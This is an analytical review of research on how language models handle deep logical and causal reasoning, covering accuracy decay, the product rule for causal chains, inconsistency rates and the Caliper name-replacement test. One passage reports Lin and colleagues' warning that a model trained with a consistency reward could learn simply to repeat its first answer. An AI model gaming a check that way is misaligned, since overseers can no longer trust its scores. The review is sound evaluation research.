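| Updates | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, variables (p = 0.987) | Gemini 2.0 Flash, grid (p = 0.930) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, grid (p = 0.929) |
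|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97.5% (formula: 94%) | 65% (70%) | 57.5% (69%) |
| 10 | 90% (88%) | 55% (48%) | 25% (48%) |
| 20 | 67.5% (77%) | 10% (23%) | 7.5% (23%) |
| 35 | 70% (63%) | 17.5% (8%) | 15% (8%) |
| 50 | 55% (52%) | 0% (3%) | 10% (3%) |

The formula fits the first two columns well, given that a score from 40 trials can easily be off by 15 points. It fits the last column poorly, because Claude's accuracy on the grid dropped much faster than predicted and then levelled off. Chapra and colleagues report that the formula explains over 90% of the variance on these two tasks, but for Claude on the grid it explains only about a quarter. Gemini and Claude have nearly the same p on the grid, yet at ten updates one was right more than twice as often as the other.

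If some trials are much easier than others, accuracy should drop steeply at first and then decline slowly. For example, if p is 0.8 in half the trials and 0.99 in the rest, accuracy is 64% after 5 steps and 30% after 50. A single p calculated from the 5-step score would predict 1% after 50.

Lucky answers also keep accuracy above zero after many updates. On the task with ten agents, Claude scored 35% after 5 updates, 5% after 10 and still 5% after 50, where the accuracy expected from its fitted p of 0.863 is practically zero. In 56% of its correct answers on that task, the written steps had already diverged from the correct ones. Labelling each agent's position in the prompt raised Claude's score at 15 updates to 20%, from 0 out of 20 with the standard prompt.

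### Depth 10 against 64 steps

Al-Negheimish and colleagues tested eight reasoning models released between February and April 2026. All were nearly perfect on shallow puzzles, but most fell toward 50% accuracy beyond depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed accurate through depth 12, dropped sharply between depths 14 and 16, and was near chance at depth 22. GPT-5.5 did best, staying accurate up to depth 16 and scoring 67% at depth 20, where the median program has 1,820 rules.

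Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, used a simpler task with rules such as "If X0 then X1" and "If X1 then X2", but with random strings in place of the symbols. Given X0, the model must say whether the last symbol in the chain is true, false or indeterminate. Most of the sixteen models scored at or near 100% up to 64 steps. At 128 steps, all seven instruction-tuned models, which answer briefly without writing out long reasoning, scored 100%, while the weakest reasoning model scored 70%.

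| | Prolog puzzles | Straight chains |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 8 reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters |
| Questions | 200 per depth | 20 per length |
| Rules needed | 95 at depth 10, about 2,400 at depth 22 (medians) | 1 to 128 |
| Correct answer | Provable in half the cases | Always "True" |
| Limit on the reply | 64,000 tokens (82,000 for Qwen models) | 128 tokens for instruction-tuned models, 6,144 to 8,192 for reasoning models |
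| Replies cut off by the limit | Count as failures | Left out of the score |

The difference in units explains part of the conflict, since a Prolog puzzle at depth 10 requires more rule applications than a straight chain of 64. But it can't explain all of it. Four of the open models in the Prolog study (DeepSeek-V4-Pro and three Qwen models) averaged 69.8% at depth 10. If they guessed after an error, about 40% of their proofs were error-free. A typical proof at this depth establishes about 229 statements, 95 by applying a rule and the rest by looking up a fact. That implies a p of 0.91 per level but 0.996 per statement. At 0.996 per step, a model would complete a straight chain of 128 steps about 60% of the time. Islam and colleagues' models did far better, though several were older and much smaller than DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

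The most likely reason is that "True" was always the correct answer. A 128-token reply has no room for 128 written steps, so the instruction-tuned models either followed the whole chain internally or relied on something easier. The later phases of the study suggest that at least some models did the latter. In the second phase, Islam and colleagues kept the chain at four steps and added up to 128 irrelevant rules, and the answer was still "True". In the third, they used a five-step chain, added a statement that contradicts one of its intermediate results, and scored only "Indeterminate" as correct. A program that always prints "True" would get 100%, 100% and 0% in the three phases. Gemma 3 27B got exactly these scores, and all the other instruction-tuned models scored at or near zero in the third phase.

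Llama 3.1 8B did not always answer "True", since its accuracy fell to 90% with 32 irrelevant rules. The reasoning model gpt-oss:20b answered every counted question correctly at 128 steps and chose "Indeterminate" for 72.5% of the contradictory ones, which suggests that it followed the chains. The third phase is a doubtful test of reasoning because, in classical logic, contradictory premises imply every statement, including the one in the question, and the prompt didn't tell models how to handle contradictions. Islam and colleagues acknowledge this and say the study needs a balanced set of correct answers. Removing one link from half the chains would provide one.

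Straight chains are also easier to follow. Each symbol leads to exactly one other, and the published example lists the rules in order. The rules in the Prolog programs are shuffled, often require several conditions at once, and sometimes swap the order of the objects in a relation. For each fact, the programs also contain a nearly identical one about different objects, so a solver has to check the names as well as the property.

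Sample sizes and scoring also favour the straight chains, though they matter less. A score of 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 84%. Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored 100% at 128 steps, but on only three replies, because Islam and colleagues excluded those that hit a length limit. In the Prolog study, the two Qwen3.5 models failed mainly by running out of tokens, even at depth 10.

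### Why so many answers were "unprovable"

As the Prolog puzzles got deeper, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 answered more often that the query was unprovable. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly judged 97 of the 100 provable queries unprovable. Al-Negheimish and colleagues interpret this as models effectively giving up.

Ordinary errors would produce the same bias. A provable query looks unprovable if the solver overlooks any one of the hundreds or thousands of facts it needs. To make the opposite mistake, the solver must miss the one altered fact and find everything else. The explanations that models gave fit this account. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 unprovable queries at depth 22, but according to its reasoning summaries, it identified the altered fact in only 34 of them. In 21 cases it blamed a statement that was in fact provable, and in the other 29 it gave a vague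 explanation or none. (GPT-5.5 itself did most of this classification, and the researchers checked a tenth of it by hand.)

At the greatest depths, however, the models can't have written out the whole proof. A median program at depth 22 requires about 5,600 statements, while GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote fewer than 20,000 tokens on average, or fewer than four per statement. Even the full allowance of 64,000 tokens would have provided only about eleven per statement. At depth 10, 20,000 tokens would allow almost 90 per statement, so lack of space is a poor explanation for errors there.

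### Separating depth from length

Median length in the Prolog study rose from 133 tokens at depth 0 to 62,000 at depth 22, and the correlation between depth and length was 0.97. A statistical model fitted to such data can't reliably separate their effects on accuracy. Al-Negheimish and colleagues therefore generated 50 programs of depth 10 and asked about statements at different levels of each, so shallow and deep queries shared the same text. They gave these 600 questions to the four open models.

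| Depth | Original puzzles: median tokens | Original puzzles: accuracy | Same programs at every depth (median 2,604 tokens): accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 133 | 99.1% | 85.5% |
| 2 | 197 | 99.1% | 83.3% |
| 4 | 351 | 97.8% | 77.3% |
| 6 | 690 | 89.5% | 76.5% |
| 8 | 1,329 | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| 10 | 2,543 | 69.8% | 68.3% |

At depth 0, the solver only has to look up a fact. Placing that fact in a longer program lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, and going from depth 0 to depth 10 within the same programs lowered it by another 17. The two effects are similar in size for these models. But the added text at depth 0 is rules and facts the query doesn't need, so the first effect combines length with distraction. The second combines depth with branching, because a query higher up in the program also depends on more rules.

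Islam and colleagues' results suggest that irrelevant rules can reduce accuracy more than length does. The 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 85% on straight chains of 128 rules but 65% on four-step chains with 64 irrelevant rules, even though their text was much shorter.

Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026), in *CRiT-QA*, deliberately increase depth and distraction together. They take questions that require two to four hops between documents and replace the real people and places with invented ones, so that models can't answer from memory. They then give each question as many false trails as it has hops. Each trail leaves the correct path at a different hop and leads to an answer of a plausible type. The table shows how often a model's answer exactly matched the expected wording.

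| Model | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 45.1% | 40.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.5% | 39.7% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4o | 43.8% | 36.7% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.8% | 17.0% | 12.8% |

These declines are much gentler than p^N would predict. GPT-4o scored 43.8% on two hops, which implies p = 0.66 and a score of 19% on four hops, but it scored 31.9%. Many of the failures must therefore have had little to do with the number of hops. Strict matching is one probable cause, since Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 59% on the original questions when given just the relevant paragraphs.

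When Yun and colleagues removed the false trails, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose by about 3 points and Qwen2.5-7B's by about 5. The invented names had a larger effect, lowering the scores by 8 and 10 points. But they report the comparison without false trails only for all questions together. Scores without false trails at each number of hops would show how much of the decline is due to depth.

### Depth in causal questions

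Few studies vary reasoning depth in questions that are causal in Pearl's sense. CounterBench comes closest. It has 240 counterfactual questions at each of five levels and uses invented words for all the variables. Chen and colleagues report that accuracy fell as the number of variables rose under two prompting methods, but they don't give figures for each level. Across all levels, GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 52.8% with a plain prompt and 75.8% with CausalCoT, where guessing would score 50%. Two doctoral students averaged about 98% on a sample of 200 questions. The models tested are old, and the number of variables only roughly indicates the number of reasoning steps.

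*The Illusion of What If* measures the longest causal path in each answer. Because the researchers didn't set the length of that path, the results don't show how greater depth affects accuracy. *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (2025), in which models filled in the steps between a cause and an effect, has the same limitation. Longer chains had a larger share of valid links for some models and a smaller share for others.

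Using probabilities also makes depth harder to test, because effects shrink along a causal chain. If each variable raises the probability of the next by 80 percentage points, the first raises the probability of the third by 64 points (0.8 × 0.8), and after ten arrows the effect is only 11 points. Smaller effects are easier to lose to rounding. Asking only for the direction of the effect avoids this problem but allows a shortcut, because the solver can ignore the sizes and count the links that lower the probability of the next variable. An even number of them always gives a positive effect.

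## Whether answers about parts of a causal chain agree with the answer about the whole

Effects shrink along a causal chain by an exact rule: under certain conditions, the effect of the first variable on the last is the product of the effects in between. Researchers can therefore ask a model about each part of a chain and about the whole, and check whether the answers agree. *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues, 2025) calls the ability this tests *compositional causal reasoning*, and defines it as correctly inferring how causal quantities for parts of a graph combine into the quantity for the whole, and how the whole breaks down into its parts, in both actual and counterfactual situations.

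### When effects multiply

Take a chain X → C → Y of yes-or-no variables. Switching X on raises the probability of C from 0.1 to 0.9, and switching C on raises the probability of Y from 0.2 to 0.7. The two average treatment effects are 0.8 and 0.5, so the rule gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for the effect of X on Y. We can check this by averaging over the two possible values of C:

P(Y | do(X = on)) = 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65

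P(Y | do(X = off)) = 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.25

The difference is 0.40, as expected. The rule works because X can influence Y only by changing how often C is on. X raises the probability of C by 80 percentage points, and each of those points raises the probability of Y by half a point.

The rule fails when a second path from X to Y bypasses C. If X also directly raises the probability of Y by 0.1, whatever the value of C, then P(Y | do(X = on)) is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75 and the whole effect is 0.5, but the product of the two links is still 0.4. In a linear system, where each arrow multiplies its input by a fixed number, the whole effect is the product plus the contribution of the extra path. Maasch and colleagues give an example in which the product is 20.25 and a path that bypasses the middle variable adds 3.375.

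Multiplication can also fail without a second path. Suppose C is a dose of 0, 1 or 2, X raises it from 0 to 1, and only a dose of 2 cures anybody. Then X affects the dose and the dose affects the outcome, but X has no effect on the outcome. A hidden common cause of C and Y can also make multiplication fail. Suppose X switches C on in only half of all patients, and C switches Y on only in the other half. Both average effects are 0.5, so multiplying them gives 0.25, but X doesn't change Y in any patient.

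The graph needs a *cutpoint*, a variable that every route from X to Y passes through, but it doesn't have to be a simple chain. The routes between two cutpoints may branch and rejoin, and the rule treats everything between them as one link.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Maasch and colleagues apply the rule to a counterfactual quantity that combines two older ones:

- The *probability of necessity* concerns cases in which the cause and the effect both occurred. It is the share of them in which the effect would not have occurred without the cause.
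- The *probability of sufficiency* concerns cases in which neither occurred. It is the share of them in which the cause would have produced the effect.
- The *probability of necessity and sufficiency* concerns all cases. It is the share in which the effect would occur with the cause and would not occur without it.

González and Nori (2024), in *Does Reasoning Emerge?*, illustrate the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency with the whole numbers from 1 to 400. The cause is being divisible by 3 and the effect is being divisible by 6. The probability of necessity is 1, because no number is divisible by 6 without being divisible by 3. The probability of sufficiency is 0.5, because half of the numbers that are not divisible by 3 are even, and these would be divisible by 6 if they were also divisible by 3. González and Nori asked GPT-4 yes-or-no questions about each number, both as it is and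 supposing it were divisible by 3, and from its answers calculated probabilities of 0.984 and 0.505.

The combined quantity for a whole chain is the product of its values for the links if no cause ever prevents its effect, a condition called *monotonicity*. In the example with X, C and Y, C then depends on X in 80% of cases, and Y depends on C in 50%. Y depends on X when both are true, which happens in 40% of cases if the two are independent. Under monotonicity, the combined quantity always equals the average treatment effect. Without monotonicity, X may bring about Y in some cases by preventing C, which would have prevented Y. The product leaves out these cases.

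The probability of necessity alone does not multiply across links. In the same chain, it is 0.8/0.9 = 0.89 for the first link and 0.5/0.7 = 0.71 for the second. The product is 0.63, but the correct value for the whole chain is 0.4/0.65 = 0.62. Maasch and colleagues prove that the value for the whole chain also depends on how sufficient the first cause is, so two chains with the same probability of necessity at each link can have different overall values.

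### Right, consistent, both or neither

An estimate has *external validity* if it is close to the correct value. Two estimates of the same quantity have *internal consistency* if they are close to each other. Maasch and colleagues multiply a model's answers about the parts, then compare the product with the correct value to test external validity and with the model's own answer about the whole to test internal consistency. The product can pass or fail each test, which gives four combinations, shown here for the chain whose correct overall effect is 0.40.

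| Product of the parts | Effect of X on C | Effect of C on Y | Product | Answer about the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and consistent | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Valid but inconsistent | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Consistent but invalid | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Neither | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The model in the second row gets the links right but may have failed to subtract 0.25 when calculating the answer for the whole chain. The model in the third row combines the links correctly, but its answer for the whole chain is wrong because it gets the first link wrong. A test that covered only the whole chain would mark both models wrong and give full marks to the model in the last row, whose answers contradict each other.

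Researchers can check consistency even when they don't know the correct answer. The number of possible checks grows quickly with the number of cutpoints. A graph with nine cutpoints has 55 cause-and-effect pairs to ask about, counting only the cutpoints and the two ends. The answers yield 511 products to compare with the answer about the whole chain.

*Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses another check that needs no answer key. A model answers a question, answers it again after a change to the facts, and answers a third time after a second change that undoes the first. The first and third answers should agree. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, most of the open models tested were right more often than they were consistent. On questions about short Python programs, models were generally consistent more often than they were right. This check is easier to pass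 by accident than the product rule, because a model can repeat its first answer, and a match doesn't show that the middle answer was right. Lin and colleagues warn that a model could learn to repeat its first answer if the check were used as a reward in training.

### Eight guests at a candy party

Maasch and colleagues tried their method on one graph with eight variables, presented as a story about eight guests who receive candies. Each guest is happy if they get at least seven candies or if certain other guests are happy. Xinyu's happiness can make Ara, Becca and Celine happy, and Ara's or Becca's can also make Celine happy. Celine's happiness can make Daphne happy, and Daphne's can make Yasmin happy through Emma and Fox. Celine and Daphne are the cutpoints.

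For each of six pairs of guests, the researchers generated 1,000 distributions of candies. They asked one factual and one counterfactual question about each distribution, such as whether Yasmin would be happy if Xinyu were unhappy regardless of her candies. They collected five replies to each question, or 10,000 per pair, and repeatedly drew one reply from each set of five to get 1,000 estimates of the probability of necessity and sufficiency. A model passed for a pair if at least 90% of these estimates were within 10% of the correct value. Because the estimates reuse the same questions and replies, they measure how much a model's replies vary but provide little evidence of how it would do on other graphs.

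The seven models were Phi-3-Mini, Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1, a version of Llama 3.1 trained for mathematics, GPT-4o and o1. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was the only reasoning model. Four of the models, including GPT-4o and o1, were also tested with two worked examples in the prompt.

Only o1 gave valid and consistent results throughout, and its errors did not grow with the number of intermediate variables. The other six models produced no acceptable estimates of the effect of Xinyu on Yasmin, with or without worked examples. Without the examples, at most 3% of GPT-4o's estimates of any quantity were acceptable. With them, an average of over 77% of its estimates for the parts and over 95% of the products were acceptable, but none of its estimates for the whole were. The products can only have been acceptable more often than the parts because errors in some parts offset errors in others.

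Maasch and colleagues calculated the products themselves and asked GPT-4o only to work out who was happy, which takes more steps for Yasmin than for Celine. Mistakes in the longer calculation would produce the same inconsistency even in a model that could apply the product rule correctly. The results therefore don't fully support their comparison of GPT-4o to a student who passes a quiz mostly from memory and doesn't notice that two questions are equivalent.

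The models' written replies contained several kinds of mistake:

- **Numbers.** Llama 2 wrote that Celine wanted at least seven candies "but got only 10".
- **Missing causes.** GPT-4o left Fox out of the guests who could make Yasmin happy.
- **Faulty logic.** GPT-4o noted that Celine was happy and that she could make Daphne happy, then concluded that Daphne was unhappy.
- **Stopping early.** GPT-4o declared Celine unhappy without checking Becca, who had enough candies to make her happy.

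For every model except o1 and GPT-4o with worked examples, the average error rose steadily with the number of intermediate variables. With examples, GPT-4o's error was more than ten times as large for six intermediate variables as for three. Part of this rise comes from how the researchers measured error. Yasmin's happiness depends on Xinyu's only if all seven other guests, including Yasmin, get too few candies, which is rare, so the correct value is small. As an example, the table shows the values if each guest has a 60% chance of getting too few.

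| Cause and effect | Variables in between | Guests who must get too few candies | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celine and Daphne | 0 | 1 | 60% |
| Xinyu and Celine | 2 | 3 | 21.6% |
| Daphne and Yasmin | 2 | 3 | 21.6% |
| Xinyu and Daphne | 3 | 4 | 13.0% |
| Celine and Yasmin | 3 | 4 | 13.0% |
| Xinyu and Yasmin | 6 | 7 | 2.8% |

The product rule holds here, since 21.6% × 60% × 21.6% is 2.8%. But an estimate must be within 10% of the correct value, which allows a net error of 60 cases in 1,000 for Celine and Daphne and only two for Xinyu and Yasmin. Relative error would therefore rise steeply even if a model misjudged the same share of cases at every distance. The result for six intermediate variables also comes from one pair of guests.

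The prompt included the instruction to be "as concise as possible", which discourages written steps. This probably hurt the other models more than o1, which reasons before it gives its visible answer.

The puzzle also has a shortcut. Every rule joins its conditions with "or", and everyone's happiness affects Yasmin's, directly or through other people, so she is happy whenever anyone at the party gets at least seven candies. A solver who notices this can ignore the graph, except that Xinyu's candies don't count when the question sets Xinyu's happiness. Maasch and colleagues don't report whether o1 used this shortcut. Their question generator can mix "and" with "or" and produce larger graphs, which would remove the shortcut. They recommend much harder tasks for future work.

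### Counting errors case by case

A probability can be correct even when the answers used to calculate it are wrong. Suppose Dave's happiness depended on Anna's at one party but not at another. A model that gets both parties backwards will still get the correct rate, one party out of two. *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* (Hüyük, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced *inconsistency rates* to prevent such mistakes from cancelling out.

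For necessity, they sort every case into one of three classes: the cause and the effect both occurred and the cause was necessary, both occurred and the cause was not necessary, or at least one of them did not occur. The *necessity inconsistency rate* is the share of all cases that the model's answers put in the wrong class. The *sufficiency inconsistency rate* is defined the same way for cases in which neither occurred, and two other rates cover cases in which only one occurred.

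The rates also depend on how errors are spread across cases. Suppose a model answers a factual and a counterfactual question about each of 100 cases and gets 20 of the 200 answers wrong, for an accuracy of 90%. It misjudges at most 10 cases if it gets both answers wrong in each case where it errs, but it can misjudge 20 if each error is in a different case.

Hüyük and colleagues tested Phi-3 mini, a small model from 2024, on a simplified problem about breast cancer treatment. It got 24% of the factual and 29% of the counterfactual questions wrong. Its inconsistency rate was 20.6% for necessity and 4.3% for sufficiency. Each inconsistency rate also depends on how often the relevant situation arises, so this difference doesn't show that the model understood sufficiency better. In one of their maths problems, the cause never occurred without an intervention, so every model had a necessity inconsistency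 rate of zero. Phi-3 mini's sufficiency inconsistency rate there was 61.5%, but the average of all four rates was only 27.4%. The rates are therefore most useful for comparing models on the same problem.

Phi-3 mini's necessity and sufficiency rates on the cancer problem fell below 1% after fine-tuning on both factual and counterfactual questions. The training questions covered the same cause and effect as the test, so Hüyük and colleagues also trained on the links A → B and B → C and tested on A → C. This roughly halved the average inconsistency rate on their real-world problems.

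Working backwards from the whole to a link was harder. In a version of the candy puzzle where A also affected C directly, training on A → B and A → C barely helped with B → C. The earlier chain with a second path shows why. Its whole effect is 0.5 and its first link is 0.8, so a solver who ignored the direct path would calculate 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for the second link instead of the correct 0.5.

Xu and colleagues later calculated the necessity and sufficiency rates for several models on 50 altered GSM8K questions. o1 again did best, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama models were among the worst.

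### From "Faith and Fate" to reasoning models

In an influential earlier study, *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) suggested that language models might be unable to combine many steps reliably. They represented calculations as graphs of intermediate results and measured each graph's depth by the longest path from an input. They used three tasks: multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and choosing non-adjacent numbers from a list to get the highest sum. GPT-4 got 59% of multiplications of two three-digit numbers right, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger problems.

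Dziri and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication questions. The model became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had seen but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples spelled out every step. They concluded that the models were matching pieces of a problem to calculations in their training data instead of learning a general method. They also argued that errors accumulate as a calculation grows, and that asking a model for written steps could not remove this difficulty.

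Later models have done better than the pessimistic part of this argument predicted. Reasoning models can correct mistakes in their written steps. GPT-5 kept a running total for over 2,100 steps in the experiment in the previous section, and o1 showed no decline on the candy party problem. Accuracy still falls on deep enough problems, as the Prolog puzzles show, but at depths far greater than the 2023 results suggest.

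It is harder to tell whether models such as o1 and GPT-5 have stopped matching pieces of problems to their training data. Dziri and colleagues could investigate this in GPT-3 because they had chosen the fine-tuning examples and knew which problem sizes were missing. Outside researchers don't have that information about o1 or GPT-5, so they can't tell which test problems resemble those in the training data.

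## Replacing variable names while keeping the causal structure

Researchers can replace the familiar words in a question and see whether a model's answers change, even without access to its training data. In June 2026, Yu and Zhou did this with a procedure they call Caliper, which replaces "smoking" with X1 and "cancer" with X2 but keeps the numbers and the rest of the sentence the same. The *lexical gap* is the accuracy on the original wording minus the accuracy on the new wording, in percentage points. A model that scores 62% with the names and 54% with placeholders has a gap of 8 points.

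### How Caliper rewrites a question

Every CLadder question comes with a list of the words that stand for its variables. Caliper works from this list:

1. It finds the listed names in the question and numbers them in order of appearance.
2. It adds plurals and irregular forms, so that "wife" and "wives" get the same placeholder.
3. It replaces the longest names first, so that "tar deposit" becomes a single placeholder.
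4. It keeps everything else, including the probabilities, words such as "increase", and the correct answer.

CRASS and e-CARE have no such lists, so Yu and Zhou use a part-of-speech tagger to find the nouns in the premise, question and options, and then replace every one.

Their argument for the test is simple. Suppose a reasoner R uses only the causal graph, the probabilities and the query. The original question q and the rewritten question T(q) agree on all three, so

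R(q) = R(T(q))

for every question. If a model's answer changes, the model must have used the names. This holds only if the rewriting really leaves the question as it was, and only if the structure is enough to answer it.

A small lexical gap also doesn't show that a model reasons about causes, because a model can ignore the variable names without doing so. Clarke and colleagues trained a simple classifier on features such as the first two probabilities in a question and whether the question contains the word "increase". It got 87% of CLadder's questions right. Hardly any of its features depend on the variable names, so its lexical gap should be close to zero.

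### Where accuracy fell

Yu and Zhou first tested five models from 2024, with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters, on 500 everyday CLadder questions from each rung. The models had to answer immediately, and the score depended on whether "yes" or "no" was the more probable first token.

| Rung | Original names | Placeholders | Lexical gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing | 50.8% | 51.2% | −0.4 |
| Doing | 61.8% | 54.2% | +7.6 |
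| Imagining | 56.0% | 53.4% | +2.7 |

All five models lost between 6.2 and 9.8 points of accuracy on the intervention questions. The drop was largest for average treatment effects, where accuracy fell from 72.0% to 61.3%. Yu and Zhou point out that these questions most resemble claims a model could have memorised, such as "smoking causes cancer". On CLadder's nonsense-word questions, which have nothing familiar to remove, the average gap for interventions was about zero.

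They also compared the gap across stories. It was 21 points for questions about vaccines, 12 for smoking and −9 for water, which they explain by how strong people's causal beliefs are in each domain. The explanation fits less well for candles and penguins, which both had gaps of 18.5 points. Each figure probably rests on few questions, since CLadder has 37 meaningful stories and 500 questions spread evenly across them would give each about 14.

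Yu and Zhou then tested nine larger models, released between 2024 and 2026, with 70 billion to about a trillion parameters. These models also answered without writing out steps. The CLadder figures in the next table are for intervention questions only.

| Models | CLadder | CRASS | e-CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small models | 61.8% → 54.2% (+7.6) | 74.8% → 47.8% (+27.0) | 68.3% → 57.2% (+11.1) |
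| Nine larger models | 64.2% → 57.5% (+6.7) | 91.6% → 62.0% (+29.6) | 81.1% → 63.0% (+18.1) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +3.2 | +15.7 | +15.1 |

The small models' averages on CRASS and e-CARE exclude Qwen2.5-7B, which chose the same option every time. The larger models still had a gap. DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model, had smaller gaps than the average larger model on all three benchmarks, but about a fifth of its replies contained no usable answer.

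More recent reasoning models may have no gap on CLadder, since GPT-5.5 with reasoning did equally well on questions with everyday stories and with nonsense words in Clarke and colleagues' test. The two sets contain different questions rather than rewordings of the same ones, but each has more than 10,000.

### Prompts that narrow the gap

Yu and Zhou tried three other prompts on the five small models, again with intervention questions. One is a short version of CausalCoT. Another, the scaffold, has the model list the graph's arrows, name the query type, write the intervention in do() notation and then answer. The few-shot prompt puts five solved questions, with their original variable names, before the test question.

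| Prompt | Original names | Placeholders | Lexical gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 62.6% | 55.6% | +7.0 |
| CausalCoT | 30.9% | 25.8% | +5.1 |
| Scaffold | 57.2% | 53.4% | +3.8 |
| Five solved examples | not averaged | not averaged | +1.4 |

The scaffold nearly halved the accuracy gap between the original wording and the placeholders, but mostly by making three of the models worse. Qwen2.5-14B fell from 65.0% to 52.2% on the original wording, which is so close to chance that replacing the variable names could lower its accuracy little further. Yu and Zhou emphasise this effect, but in their results Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B improved on both wordings, and by more on the placeholders.

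Yu and Zhou limited CausalCoT's replies to 256 tokens, half of what they allowed the scaffold, so many of the unreadable replies that lowered CausalCoT's scores were probably cut off mid-analysis. If unreadable replies were equally common in both wordings, the gap between the wordings was about 10 points among readable replies, not 5.

The solved examples lowered three models' accuracy on the original wording by 6 to 11 points. With examples, Qwen2.5-14B scored 72.2% on placeholders, compared with 64.0% on the original names without examples. The other four models averaged 2.6 points higher with names than with placeholders, and all five averaged 1.4 points higher, so Qwen2.5-14B must have scored about three points higher with placeholders. Once it had seen how the questions work, it could evidently answer many of them without meaningful names, although the examples may only have taught it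 to compare two probabilities.

### Whether it is still the same question

Yu and Zhou give three questions that Qwen2.5-14B answered correctly with names but wrongly with placeholders. In one, an alarm rings with probability 42% for people who don't drink coffee and 66% for people who do, and the question is whether drinking coffee will increase the chance of the alarm ringing. Caliper replaced "drinking" but not "drink", so in the new version people still "drink coffee", but the question is whether "X2 coffee" will increase the chance of "ringing X1". A reader has to guess that X2 means drinking. If it meant banning, the correct answer would be no, which was the model's answer, with only 55% confidence.

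In another example, "freckles" becomes X3, but the final question as printed is about X2, which stands for "treatment". Caliper uses one replacement table for the whole question, so this may be a misprint.

The remaining example is better evidence that models rely on names. Assigning patients a drug treatment raises the share with low cholesterol from 71% to 76%, and lowers the share who have a sister from 48% to 8%. Will having a sister increase the chance of low cholesterol? If the assignment affects cholesterol only by changing who has a sister, the effect of a sister is

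(0.76 − 0.71) / (0.08 − 0.48) = −0.125

and the answer is no. Qwen2.5-14B said no with 99% confidence when it saw the names, and yes with 55% confidence when it saw placeholders. A small model is unlikely to have done this calculation before its first token. More likely, the idea that sisters affect cholesterol looked implausible, and "no" happened to be right.

But the calculation depends on knowing the causal graph, and all three printed questions omit the sentence CLadder normally uses to state it. If the models saw the questions in this form, the variable names were their main clue to the structure. For example, "assigned the drug treatment" suggests an experiment more clearly than "assigned the drug X1" does. In that case, even a perfect reasoner would have had good reason to use the names, and the invariance argument would fail on CLadder itself.

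Yu and Zhou acknowledge that some rewritten sentences are slightly ungrammatical. They argue that bad grammar can't be the main cause of the gap, because the gap is concentrated in certain kinds of question and disappears when the questions use nonsense words. However, the nonsense questions are a poor control for grammar. Names like "zory" and "gwet" act as nouns, and a placeholder can replace a noun without breaking the sentence, so these questions have no ungrammatical phrases like "X2 coffee".

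For CRASS and e-CARE the difficulty is more basic, because the nouns carry knowledge that the answer may require. Some items can still be answered without them. The treasure-chest item becomes something like "A X1 opens a X2 X3", and a solver can still tell that the X2 X3 would have remained closed. An e-CARE item that Yu and colleagues reprint can't be answered this way. In the original, Tom wants to go to space, and the solver must decide whether he aspired to be an astronaut or a calligrapher. Without nouns, X1 wants to go to X2 and aspired to be either an X3 or an X4, so the solver can only guess. The copper-block item from Du and colleagues falls in between, since "heats" and "burnt" still point to the right option but the solver no longer knows that the block conducts heat.

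The largest gaps come from the two benchmarks where the invariance argument is weakest. Yu and Zhou could have measured this problem by giving the placeholder items to people, but their study had no human participants. They did find that answers changed more often when more nouns were replaced. The share of originally correct e-CARE answers that became wrong rose from 21% for items with at most two replaced nouns to 37% for items with eight or more. Losing either memorised cues or knowledge needed to answer the question would produce this pattern.

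Using variable names is often sensible because a label such as "temperature" gives a forecaster useful information. In *Variable names provide priors* (2026), language models predicted numbers better when the variables had their real names than when the names were anonymous.

### Scores near chance, and 40 results that are not independent

On the observational questions, the five small models scored 50.8% with the original names, which is already near chance, so we would expect a gap near zero. Making a question harder doesn't affect a model that is guessing, so this result doesn't prove Yu and Zhou's claim that placeholders don't simply make every question harder. The same problem affects the nonsense questions, on which two models gave the same answer at least 92% of the time and the other three scored near chance.

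Average treatment effects were the only query type on which the models started well above chance, and they had the largest gap. Starting accuracy doesn't fully explain the size of the gap, though. On counterfactuals with fixed rules, the models scored 60.6% with the original names and lost only 2.8 points when the names were replaced.

The 7.6-point gap on interventions is probably real, but less precise than Yu and Zhou's 95% interval of 6.4 to 8.8 points suggests. The interval can be reproduced from the spread among the five models alone, so it leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of 500 questions.

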